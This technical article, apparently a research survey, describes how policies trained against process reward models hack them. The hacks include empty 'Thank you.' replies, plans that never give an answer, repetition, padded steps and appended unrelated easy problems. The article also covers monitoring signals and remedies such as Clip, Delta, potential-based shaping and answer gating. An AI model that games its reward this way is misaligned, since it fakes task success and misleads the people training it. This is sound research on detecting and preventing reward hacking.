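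In the run against Qwen's PRM, the template scored 1.0 because it claims nothing that could be wrong. Fluency doesn't explain the score, since this PRM penalises many fluent solutions that contain mistakes. A better explanation, which the paper gives elsewhere, is that PRMs detect local features such as the correctness of a step but miss progress towards a solution. This also fits the PRMBench results, where PRMs were weakest on redundancy. As a remedy, training a PRM to ignore style might have removed part of the gain in the Skywork run, but the template would still have scored 1.0 with Qwen's PRM.

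## How training runs collapse under learned process rewards

Training logs show how quickly policies find these exploits and whether anyone could have noticed in time. The most detailed logs come from PURE, for which Cheng and colleagues tracked about 20 metrics per run. They recorded whether answers were correct even when correctness earned no reward, so readers can see when the PRM's score diverged from real performance.

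The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. The PRM, trained from the same model on PRM800K, was good for its time, with an F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench. At each training step, the policy generated eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and the algorithm then updated the policy once.

### Planning without solving

The early collapse with summed step scores began at about training step 25, when the policy had trained on only 1,600 problems, a fifth of the dataset. The team's published records, *Logs of PURE*, cover the run beyond that point.

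| Training step | State of the run |
|---|---|
| 30 | Sharp changes in every measurement |
| 80 | Average accuracy about 30%, against 39.5% before training, and still falling |
| 300 | PRM reward rising, share of correct answers close to zero |

The policy had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. One problem asked for the value of 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which is 12. The policy wrote seven steps under neat headings. It proposed rewriting the terms with trigonometric identities, combining the constants and looking for relationships between the angles. In step 7 it proposed adding everything up to "arrive at the final numerical value", but it never gave a number.

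The complex-number example showed how summing encourages this. Cheng and colleagues point out that learning a high-scoring pattern is not always bad. Backtracking and checking one's work are patterns too, and they improve reasoning.

Training with summed rewards collapsed when a tenth of the problems had verified answers, but it was stable when all 8,000 did. It then reached an average accuracy of 51.2%, about the same as the 50.9% logged for the team's standard setup, which uses the minimum, with 8,000 verified answers. In these experiments, then, the choice between sum and minimum mattered mainly when the PRM supplied most of the reward. But Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed even with a verified reward on every problem, so full coverage does not guarantee stability. Their PRM, unlike PURE's, never gave a negative score, which may explain the difference.

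### A later collapse under the minimum

Min-form credit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on the PRM alone was stable for more than 200 steps. At about step 270, after roughly two passes through the problems, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply, because the policy had switched to "Thank you." and similar responses.

Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable for all 500 steps. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how much the PRM overrates empty responses, which may explain why the same proportion did not protect the policies of Gadetsky and colleagues. If a policy solves 70% of its problems and a tenth of the problems have verified answers, it loses an average of 0.07 of verified reward per solution by switching to empty responses. The switch still increases its total reward if the PRM scores an empty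 response more than 0.07 above a typical attempt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a language model to grade solutions by answering questions about them. Late in training, the policy learned to make the grader answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Showing the grader the reference answer for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented this. The grader was not a PRM, and it saw the reference answers in its prompt, so the result may not carry over to PURE.

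### What the accuracy scores support

The table shows the published results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with min-form credit, plus an average that leaves out AMC 2023, a set of school competition problems. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Published average | Average without AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
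| PRM only | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Verified answers only | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PRM, plus verified answers for a tenth of problems | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The published average for the PRM-only run does not match the five scores in its row, which average 48.3%, the same as for verified answers alone. Either the published average or one of the scores is wrong, and the claim that the PRM did slightly better depends on which one it is.

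The 5-point lead of the combined reward over verified answers comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% against 60.0%. That gap adds 4.5 points to the average. AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which fits a set of 40 problems, so the gap amounts to nine problems. AMC scores also swung widely when the team varied the number of verified answers. They were 65.0% with 80 answers, 82.5% with 800 and 72.5% with 8,000, while the average on the other four tests stayed between 44.1% and 46.0%.

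The other two starting models give somewhat better support for combining the rewards. Combined rewards beat verified answers alone by 3.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and AMC contributed at most 1 point to either lead. The 3.8-point lead is uncertain, though, because the paper also lists a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B in its temperature comparison, with an average of 45.6%, not 47.6%. That run's five scores are identical to those of the PRM-only run in the main results, so one of the two rows is probably mislabelled.

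All of these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run. The team saved the model every 50 training steps, so a 500-step run offered about ten chances to get a lucky score. Reporting the best checkpoint also hides the collapse. Cheng and colleagues say in their blog post that the PRM-only model dates from before the hacking began, so its score shows what the PRM can contribute if someone stops the run in time.

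The PRM did appear to speed up learning. Runs that used it needed about 30% as many training steps as the run with verified answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the PRM and score solutions with it.

### Repetition that still earns a reward

A different kind of collapse occurred even with verified answers. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the combined reward but doubled the process rewards, and rewards and accuracy fell sharply at training step 365.

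The failure was traced with two measurements: the share of responses cut off at the 8,192-token length limit, and a repetition score. The score compares the text starting at each point in a response with the text starting at every other point. If two of these passages begin with the same long string, the response is repeating itself. Responses that scored above 0.2 counted as highly repetitive.

Up to step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, but this did no visible harm, and no correct response was cut off or highly repetitive. At step 361, the answer-checking program accepted cut-off or highly repetitive responses for the first time. Length and repetition then rose steeply in both correct and wrong responses until about step 380. The run made one update per training step and collapsed five updates after the first abnormal reading.

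The program checked only the answer, so a response could give the right one, repeat itself and still earn the full reward. The PRM didn't detect the repetition either, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of such text in its training data. When a response is scored by its lowest-scoring step, repeating a correct line doesn't lower the score. The collapse may also have been fast because long responses contain more tokens to reinforce. If every token counts equally in the update, a response of 8,192 tokens has as much influence as about ten responses of 800 tokens.

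Cheng and colleagues conclude that these falsely positive examples cause the collapse. The timing is consistent with this, but their own test was inconclusive. Giving such responses a reward of 0 instead of 1 hardly helped. They say this is because the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the repetition score cannot detect. That is plausible, but something else, such as the doubled process rewards, could also have made the run unstable.

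A reward that depended on a correct outcome also failed to prevent the repeated critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. The model had to choose the better of two responses. It earned 1 for choosing correctly, plus a bonus of up to 1 if its critique matched a human's, and 0 for choosing incorrectly, regardless of its critique.

The total reward can rise even when repetition makes the choices less accurate. Suppose a correct choice and the bonus are each worth 1, and the model chooses correctly 80% of the time and earns the bonus on 30% of its correct choices. Its average reward is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If repetition lowers accuracy to 75% but raises the share of correct choices that earn the bonus to 60%, the average reward rises to 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.20.

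In the same work, the researchers trained one reward model to predict the critique bonus and left it fixed, while they kept retraining another on the policy's new critiques. Both started with similar accuracy, but the fixed model gradually became less accurate as the policy changed, and the retrained one did not.

### Fooling a generative PRM

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against 14-billion-parameter generative PRMs. They first fine-tuned the policy to tag each step and the final answer, then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. In their main design, the PRM judges each step and ends with a verdict on whether the answer is right, and they use only this verdict as the reward. They tested one PRM that gives a reason for each judgement, one that gives only the judgements, and an ORM that gives only the final verdict.

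The two PRM runs and the ORM run all failed at first. With either PRM, the average reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems fell almost to zero. The ORM run progressed smoothly until about step 400, then suddenly collapsed.

The policy had learned to append easy problems to its solutions. In one example, a walker covers 9 kilometres at two speeds, and the task is to find how many minutes the walk takes at a third speed, including a coffee stop. The correct answer is 204. The policy correctly found the first speed, 2.5 kilometres per hour, and gave that as its answer. It then added an unrelated exercise, multiplying a two-entry matrix by −1/2, solved it correctly and repeated it. The PRM scored the response 1.0.

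A format check stopped the exploit without any change to the PRM. A response gets no reward unless it has exactly one tagged answer and one boxed expression, with no text after the answer. The ORM had failed too, so the weakness was not specific to step scores, although the policies trained with PRMs exploited it much sooner.

Using the individual step judgements in the reward created further exploits. Rahman and colleagues tried three designs:

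| Design | How the steps count | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Step-augmented reward | 40% for the share of correct steps, 60% for the verdict | To write more and smaller steps |
| Selective advantage | The verdict's advantage applies only to steps whose judgement agrees with it | To write more steps |
| Global step reward | Each of K steps earns +1/K or −1/K, blended with the verdict | To put the whole solution in one step |

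Under the step-augmented reward, the number of solution steps and the reward rose together. One problem asked for the sum of all bases b above 9 for which 17 in base b divides 97 in base b. At training step 80, the policy solved it in 19 steps. At training step 270, it took 39, starting with a remark that it needed to understand the problem. Converting the two numbers to base 10 went from two steps to nine. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, so measuring accuracy on this problem would not have revealed the change.

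Selective advantage drops the penalty for correct steps in failed solutions and the reward for wrong steps in successful ones. If a failed solution has 40 steps and the PRM marks two as wrong, only those two become less likely. The PRM struggled to judge long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so failed solutions could avoid the penalty by adding steps. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it kept growing. Even so, selective advantage had the highest accuracy of the designs compared on three benchmarks, 44.0% against 41.1% for the verdict alone.

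The baseline favours solutions with fewer steps, as PURE's per-step baseline did. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the single-step solutions to the division by K, which gives one correct step a reward of 1 but each of ten correct steps only 0.1. Those ten rewards still add up to 1, so the division alone doesn't explain the preference. Suppose a group contains one correct solution in a single step and another in ten. The average reward over all 11 steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. Before scaling, the single step has an advantage of 1 − 0.18 = +0.82, while the first of the ten steps has 1 − 10 × 0.18 = −0.82, so the training code penalises a correct solution for being split up. The PRM also tended to accept the first part of a single-step solution, so later mistakes often went unpunished.

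With the format checks in place, the verdict-only reward worked well. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, first with greedy decoding and then averaged over 16 sampled solutions per problem. The second average is calculated from the paper's per-benchmark scores.

| Training | Greedy (%) | 16 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Verified answers | 43.9 | 41.4 |
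| PRM without reasons | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| PRM with reasons | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The PRM with reasons beat verified answers on every benchmark in the 16-sample averages, so its lead does not depend on a few lucky greedy answers. The PRM without reasons did no better than verified answers. Random rewards produced no improvement, which rules out the explanation that any reward would have helped this model. The result shows that a grader that reasons through each step can provide a good reward. But because the successful reward was a single verdict per solution, the result is little evidence about whether it is safe to reward the policy for individual steps.

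### Warning signs

**Step count** can rise or fall. It doubled in the base-conversion example and fell to one under the global step reward. Tokens per step help distinguish a shorter solution from one that has only lost its step boundaries, as happened in PURE's runs with a per-step baseline.

Length is easy to track but can look normal throughout a collapse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to write explanations against a deliberately weakened grader, while an exact grader scored the same text. After 150 training steps, the weakened grader's score was 0.940, but the exact score on held-out cases had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Word counts stayed normal, but the amount the explanations cited changed within the first third of training, so the useful measurement was one that tracked the content of the task.

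Treating length as the cause can also waste time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose responses grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed at step 1302. The researchers doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1416. They concluded that the reward was at fault.

Repetition clearly signaled PURE's step-365 collapse, but only five updates before the end. That is too late for a person who checks charts once an hour, though an automatic rule could stop the run in time. Repetition must be measured separately for correct and wrong responses, because wrong responses had long been repetitive without causing trouble. A measure based on exact matches also becomes less useful once the policy has an incentive to avoid it.

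KL distance from the starting model can reveal a sudden change in what the policy writes. If the starting model writes "Thank you." once in a million responses and the policy now always writes it, the distance is ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8. By comparison, on a problem that the starting model solves a quarter of the time, a policy that wrote only that model's correct solutions, in their original proportions, would be at a distance of ln 4 ≈ 1.4. Useful training also changes wording and method, so no fixed threshold separates learning from hacking, but a sudden jump is a good reason to read some responses. PURE's penalty of 0.001 per unit of KL would have reduced the "Thank you." policy's reward by only about 0.014, far too little to stop it.

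**A process score that rises while accuracy stays flat or falls** is the most direct sign. When *VeriGate* used aggregated PRM scores as the only reward, those scores rose quickly while the verified score stayed nearly flat. The sign can also appear before a run collapses. In the agent run, accuracy on held-out questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1000, about 300 steps before the collapse, while the training score stood at about 0.50.

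This check requires known answers for some problems, but the reward doesn't have to use them. PURE's logs also include a "match" rate, the share of solutions where the PRM total is positive and the answer is correct, or the total is non-positive and the answer is wrong. This rate measures how well the PRM judges the policy's current solutions, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

Held-out problems measure accuracy better than training problems do. PURE's run on verified answers had the highest share of correct answers during training but not the highest benchmark average. Small samples are also noisy. If a tenth of the problems in a PURE batch have answers, they provide only about 51 solutions, so a drop of several points at one training step could easily be chance.

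Saving checkpoints often lets researchers return to a version of the model from before the collapse. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that stopping training when validation accuracy peaked avoided the damage, but the grader remained just as easy to exploit.

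## Limiting what steps can earn by clipping and differencing

Stopping a run before it collapses saves the model but doesn't remove the incentive that leads to collapse. Gao and colleagues tried to remove it with two methods, Clip and Delta, which change how step scores are converted into rewards without changing the PRM. Both limit the total reward a solution can get from its steps, as min-form credit does in a different way.

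### Charging only for bad steps

Clip compares each step score with a threshold η and passes on the difference only when it is negative:

reward for step k = min(rₖ − η, 0)

The table applies this rule, with η = 0.8, to a five-step solution that goes wrong in step 4. The scores are illustrative, and the returns omit the reward for the answer.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
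| Step score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Clip reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.60 |
| Return with Clip | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.60 |

The three good steps earn nothing, and the two bad ones together reduce the total by 1.10. No solution can earn more than zero from its steps, so padding cannot raise the total. In the solution that earned 146.42, the five opening steps from "Understand pattern" to "Solve" would earn 0 instead of 4.78, and each one-word step at the end would reduce the total by at least 0.60.

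Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's reward, like the per-step penalty discussed earlier, but sets any positive result to zero. The threshold is as hard to choose as the size of that penalty, because a high threshold penalizes hard, useful steps more than vacuous ones, and a low one fails to penalize more of the mistakes that the PRM overrates.

Vacuous steps therefore survive under Clip. They no longer earn a reward, but they carry no penalty either, so on hard problems the policy can still do better by writing them than by attempting a solution. Suppose the policy has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and a failed attempt contains two steps that score 0.2, for a total penalty of 1.2. If a correct answer earns 5 points, an attempt earns 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.58 on average, while a few harmless remarks with no attempt earn 0.

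### Crediting each step with its own score

Delta gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are

rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the last two,
rₖ for the second-to-last step,
0 for the last step.

The last step gets no process reward because the check on the answer already covers it. Adding the rewards from step k onwards makes all the later scores cancel:

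(rₖ − rₖ₊₁) + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ₊₂) + … + (r_(K−2) − r_(K−1)) + r_(K−1) = rₖ

This is called a telescoping sum. The total from the first step onward is r₁, which cannot exceed 1 no matter how long the solution gets. With the weights from the training runs, the return at any step k before the last is rₖ + 5 · Correct.

Gao and colleagues also combined the two remedies, clipping the scores first and then taking differences. For the same five steps, the results are:

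| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta reward | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.55 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Return with Delta | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Return with Clip, then Delta | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

Training credits each step with its return, and the returns drop at step 4, where the mistake is, even though step 3 gets the largest Delta reward. Clip alone gave the same return of −1.10 to the mistake and to the three good steps before it, while combining Clip with Delta penalizes only the mistake.

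Delta caps the total but still favours steps that score well. A vacuous step at 0.95 has a return 0.15 higher than a useful step at 0.80. With 5 points for a correct answer, the vacuous step has the higher expected return unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points, and the policy faces the same choice at the next step. Clipping scores before differencing removes this preference when both steps score above the threshold, because both scores become 0.

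### A small gain over verified answers

Gao and colleagues tested the remedies on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, using the same PRM whose summed scores had ruined the policy in one epoch. The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set after five epochs of training with the success reward, alone or combined with step scores.

| Reward in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampling accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
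| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, whereas normalising the step scores had only delayed it. They did little to improve accuracy. The best greedy result was 0.86 points higher than with the success reward, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, a difference that chance alone could produce. The model solved 5 more problems with Delta alone than with the success reward, and 14 fewer with Clip alone.

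Results on five more Qwen models, with up to 7 billion parameters, strengthen the case somewhat. Across all six models, adding Clip and Delta to the success reward changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, averaging +0.36. Sampling accuracy rose for every model, by an average of 1.24 points, which is unlikely to be luck, but the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by an average of only 0.12 points. The policies became more reliable on problems they could already solve, with little sign that they learned to solve new ones.

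### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Progress rewards reverse the difference, so each step earns its score minus the previous score. The total telescopes to the last score minus the score of the question alone. If the question in the example scores 0.90, the five rewards are +0.05, −0.05, −0.05, −0.55 and −0.10, which add up to 0.20 − 0.90 = −0.70. The mistake gets the largest penalty, and a step that doesn't change the score earns nothing.

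This is the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues studied in 1999. In their notation, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ, the potential, can be any function of the state. For a written solution, the state is the problem plus the text so far. Their theorem is that adding F to a task's rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The reason is that F shifts the optimal value of every action available in state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the best action stays the best.

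Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that isn't potential-based may change the best policy, though it can be harmless in a particular task. The exception is an added reward that only rescales the original reward by a positive constant. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where some facts about the task's dynamics are known.

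The guarantee has conditions. Without discounting, every episode must end, and the potential of the end state must be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the extra rewards over an episode of N moves:

total = γᴺ · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential, Φ(s₀), is the same for every solution to a problem, but the final potential depends on what the policy wrote. In his counterexample, an agent can choose an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The added rewards make it prefer the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential of both endings to zero makes the agent prefer the ending with a reward of 100.

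In the five-step example, that fix changes the last reward from −0.10 to −0.30 and the total to −0.90. Every other solution to the problem would get the same total, whether its reasoning was good or bad. A process reward that meets all the conditions therefore doesn't affect which finished solution is best and only makes the credit arrive earlier. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that, for several reinforcement learning algorithms, a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts from different value estimates. The extra rewards can speed up learning, but they cannot teach a policy to prefer correct answers reached by sound reasoning over those reached by luck.

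| Scheme | Total process reward | Meets the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | Can grow with every step | No |
| Clip | Zero minus the shortfalls | No |
| Delta | First step's score | No |
| Progress, final score kept | Last score minus first | Only if every finished solution gets the same final score |
| Progress, final potential set to zero | Minus the question's score | Yes |

Although Delta uses differences, it can still favor a high-scoring step over one that is more likely to lead to a correct answer, because the return it gives a step includes that step's own score. A potential-based reward depends only on the text as it stands before and after the step, whereas Delta's reward also depends on the next step.

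Some papers from 2026 use the potential-based form without claiming the theorem's guarantee. *TACO* (2026) rewards an agent for the change in its ability to answer correctly after using tools. It presents the theorem only as a soundness argument, because GRPO normalises the rewards and the correctness test only approximates the true value. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats the theorem as a model of good credit assignment, in which credit is positive along error-free steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards.

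*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score for a model's thinking as the potential and shows that the rewards add up to the score of the finished response. That sum is the final term that Grześ warns about. It differs between responses, so telescoping alone does not preserve the best policy. Telescoping also reduces the step rewards to a single learned score for the whole response, much like an ORM's.

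### Rewarding progress under another model

Setlur and colleagues also reward progress, which they define as the change in the chance of reaching a correct answer. They measure that chance for a separate model, called the prover, rather than the policy being trained.

Progress measured under the policy itself is the same quantity as the policy's advantage. Training on outcome rewards already uses that advantage, so adding it again pushes the policy in the same direction and contributes nothing new. A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step, so almost every step shows zero progress. Steps also show almost no progress under a very weak prover, because it fails from all of them.

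The paper's favoured provers are best-of-K policies, which write K solutions and keep a correct one if there is one. If the policy succeeds with probability Q after a step, the best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The table compares a candidate step after which the policy itself would succeed 10% of the time with one after which it would succeed 30% of the time.

| Prover | After the weaker step | After the better step | Difference |
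|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the steps most clearly. It also worked best, ahead of best-of-2 and best-of-32, when Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search for solutions. Their theory bounds how much one update improves the policy. The bound rises when the prover's progress varies more across the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover and the policy rank those steps in opposite orders.

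In training, each step gets the credit

Q_policy(step) + α · progress_prover(step)

where the first term is the policy's chance of a correct answer after the step. The second term covers only the step's own progress, without the progress of later steps. This choice is important. If training summed the progress to the end and the estimates were exact, the sum would telescope to the correctness of the answer minus a constant, and the prover would no longer affect the update. The method keeps the prover's influence by giving up the theorem's guarantee.

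Setlur and colleagues trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on MATH. To predict progress, they trained a verifier from the 9-billion-parameter model on more than 300,000 partial solutions, estimating the success rate of each from 20 completions. Reinforcement learning with progress rewards raised test accuracy by 11% for the smaller policy and 15% for the larger one. Both gains were more than 7% above those from outcome rewards alone, and the runs needed about a sixth as many training steps to match the outcome-only accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, so a weak prover can help a stronger policy.

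These gains are much larger than those from Clip and Delta, and they extended to new problems. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller policy solved over 7% more problems than its outcome-only counterpart. However, the larger gains can't be attributed to progress alone, because the two studies used policies from different model families and the smaller Gemma policy learned from a verifier more than four times its size.

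Progress rewards remove one incentive for padding. Restating the question earned 0.9 when the reward was a strong prover's success rate, but it earns 0 when the reward is the change in that rate. *SHAPE* (2026) goes further by penalizing such steps, using a potential-based reward whose discount depends on length. If the potential stays at 0.9 and the discount γ is 0.98, a step earns 0.98 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.018. The original theorem assumes a fixed discount, so it doesn't cover one that varies with length.

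Any step that wrongly raises the verifier's estimate still earns credit. Setlur and colleagues set α to 5 for the smaller policy, so a false rise of 0.2 earns as much credit as a correct answer. Their verifier also stayed fixed while the policy changed. The gains held up in their runs, but they capped responses at 512 tokens, which leaves far less room for exploits than PURE's 8,192.

### Bounded rewards with wrong scores

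A ceiling on the return limits how much a policy can gain from an exploit, but it does not make the PRM's scores right. *PAPO* (2026) reports a run whose only reward was a rubric-based score of response quality, with a maximum of 1.0. Accuracy rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Responses then grew much longer because wordy answers scored higher. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum.

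*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a slower form of overoptimization with a PRM that estimates an agent's future success. The process reward on validation tasks kept rising while the real success rate peaked and then declined. The researchers trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping they would not share the same errors, but all their scores rose together. They suggest rewarding advantages instead of absolute success estimates, mainly because advantages tend to vary less and so make training more stable.

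GRPO can also undo the effect of a ceiling on step rewards, because its rescaling magnifies small differences between failed solutions, as it did for padding under an averaged reward. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO, so their results do not show how well Clip and Delta would work under this rescaling.

Another remedy limits how long the process reward counts. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) used GRPO to train a video-editing agent, rewarding both its individual turns and the finished result. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent spent so many turns on inspection and reflection that 44.1% of its attempts ran out of room before finishing, compared with 0.3% under outcome rewards alone. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem and kept the early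 guidance. The researchers chose that schedule after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and a different task or PRM could need an earlier cut-off.

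## Combining process scores with verified answers

Capping the process reward limits how much a policy can gain from a wrong score, but the score still affects training. Other remedies use verified answers to decide when a step score counts, or to correct the PRM during training. PURE mixed in verified answers for only a tenth of the problems, and Rahman and colleagues' format checks only rejected malformed responses. The designs below check the outcome of every training problem.

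### A sum and a gate

The simplest combination adds the process score to the verified outcome reward. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, compared this sum with a gate, which pays for reasoning only when the answer is correct. They first called the method Posterior-GRPO. Their policy writes its reasoning and then a program. A learned model gives the reasoning as a whole a score r between 0 and 1, so it is not strictly a PRM. Correct is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. Leaving out a reward for correct formatting, the two rules are

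sum: reward = Correct + r

gate: reward = Correct + Correct · r

The table applies both rules to a group of four solutions with illustrative scores and gives the GRPO advantages.

| Solution | r | Reward, sum | Reward, gate | Advantage, sum | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | +1.31 | +1.33 |
| Right answer, weak reasoning | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | +0.33 | +0.60 |
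| Wrong answer, perfect steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.97 |
| Wrong answer, poor steps | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −1.47 | −0.97 |

When the process score is added to the reward for a correct answer, the wrong answer with perfect steps receives a reward of 1.0, and training barely discourages it. Counting the process score only when the answer is correct reduces that reward to zero, so training discourages both wrong answers equally.

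The sum and the gate differ more when every solution in a group is wrong. The sum then reinforces the wrong solutions with the best process scores, and GRPO's rescaling can make a wrong solution's advantage as large as a correct one's, as it did for padding. Giving the answer more weight doesn't help, because Correct is 0 for the whole group. The gate gives every solution a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

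Three papers found that adding process scores to the verified reward works badly. When Fan and colleagues added the reasoning score directly, it rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on coding problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added 0.8 times the average step score to the outcome reward on mathematics problems. All three policies they trained this way were less accurate than those trained on verified answers alone, by 1.9, 2.6 and 7.9 percentage points. Solutions also grew uncontrollably long, as expected when step scores are averaged. *VeriGate* reports that adding the verified reward to every step score, at several weights, brought no consistent improvement.

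The gate is weaker when every solution in a group passes. The advantages then depend only on the reasoning scores, and GRPO's rescaling magnifies even small differences between those scores. The policy can therefore still learn to write reasoning that merely scores well, as long as its programs work.

Fan and colleagues' scorer was also weak at its main task. On 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning about programming problems, it ranked the sound reasoning higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But their policy shows no obvious sign of exploiting the scorer. The reasoning score rose gradually, and the policy produced 23.4% fewer tokens than one trained without the score.

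### Choosing which solutions to train on

Ye and colleagues keep step scores out of the reward altogether. Their method, PROF, has the policy write more solutions than the update needs and uses the PRM to discard some of them:

1. A program checks the answers and separates the correct solutions from the wrong ones.
2. The PRM scores every step. PROF averages the scores for each solution and subtracts a penalty if the solution has only one step or too many.
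3. PROF keeps a fixed number of solutions, as close to half correct and half wrong as possible. Among the correct ones, it keeps those with the highest averages.
4. GRPO trains on the remaining solutions using only their verified rewards.

Suppose five of eight solutions are correct, with average step scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and PROF keeps four solutions. It keeps the correct solutions at 0.95 and 0.90 and two of the three wrong ones. Each correct solution gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, whatever their step scores. A wrong answer with perfect step scores can never get a positive advantage, and the penalty in step 2 discourages both step inflation and writing the whole solution as one step.

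The PRM still influences what the policy learns, because correct solutions that it scores too highly are more likely to stay in the batch. But when PROF discards a correct solution, the policy simply doesn't train on it, whereas a low process score used as a reward could have given that solution a negative advantage.

The PROF-POS variant discards wrong solutions at random, whereas PROF-BOTH uses step scores to choose among them too. The paper describes PROF-BOTH as keeping wrong solutions with weak steps, but its printed formula would keep those with strong steps. Ranking correct and wrong solutions together worked worst. Wrong solutions often contain several correct steps, so their average step scores can be high, and the joint ranking removed too many of them.

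The filter is useful but far from precise. Ye and colleagues took 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, check the solutions with correct answers. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.3% of them. Discarding the half with the lowest average process scores removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. This reduced the share with flaws from about 26% to 18%. After training, Claude found flaws in 6% of the PROF policy's correct test solutions and 8% of the GRPO policy's. The difference is small and depends on the judgement of one language model.

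### Step scores as a fallback

PROF and the gate both give the policy no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, which is the case where step scores seemed most useful. *VeriGate* uses the PRM only for those groups. The table compares what determines the update under each rule.

| Answers in the group | Sum | Gate | PROF | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Process scores | Nothing | Nothing | Process scores |
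| Mixed | Both | Answers, with process scores ranking the correct solutions | Answers, on selected solutions | Answers |
| All correct | Process scores | Process scores | Nothing | Nothing |

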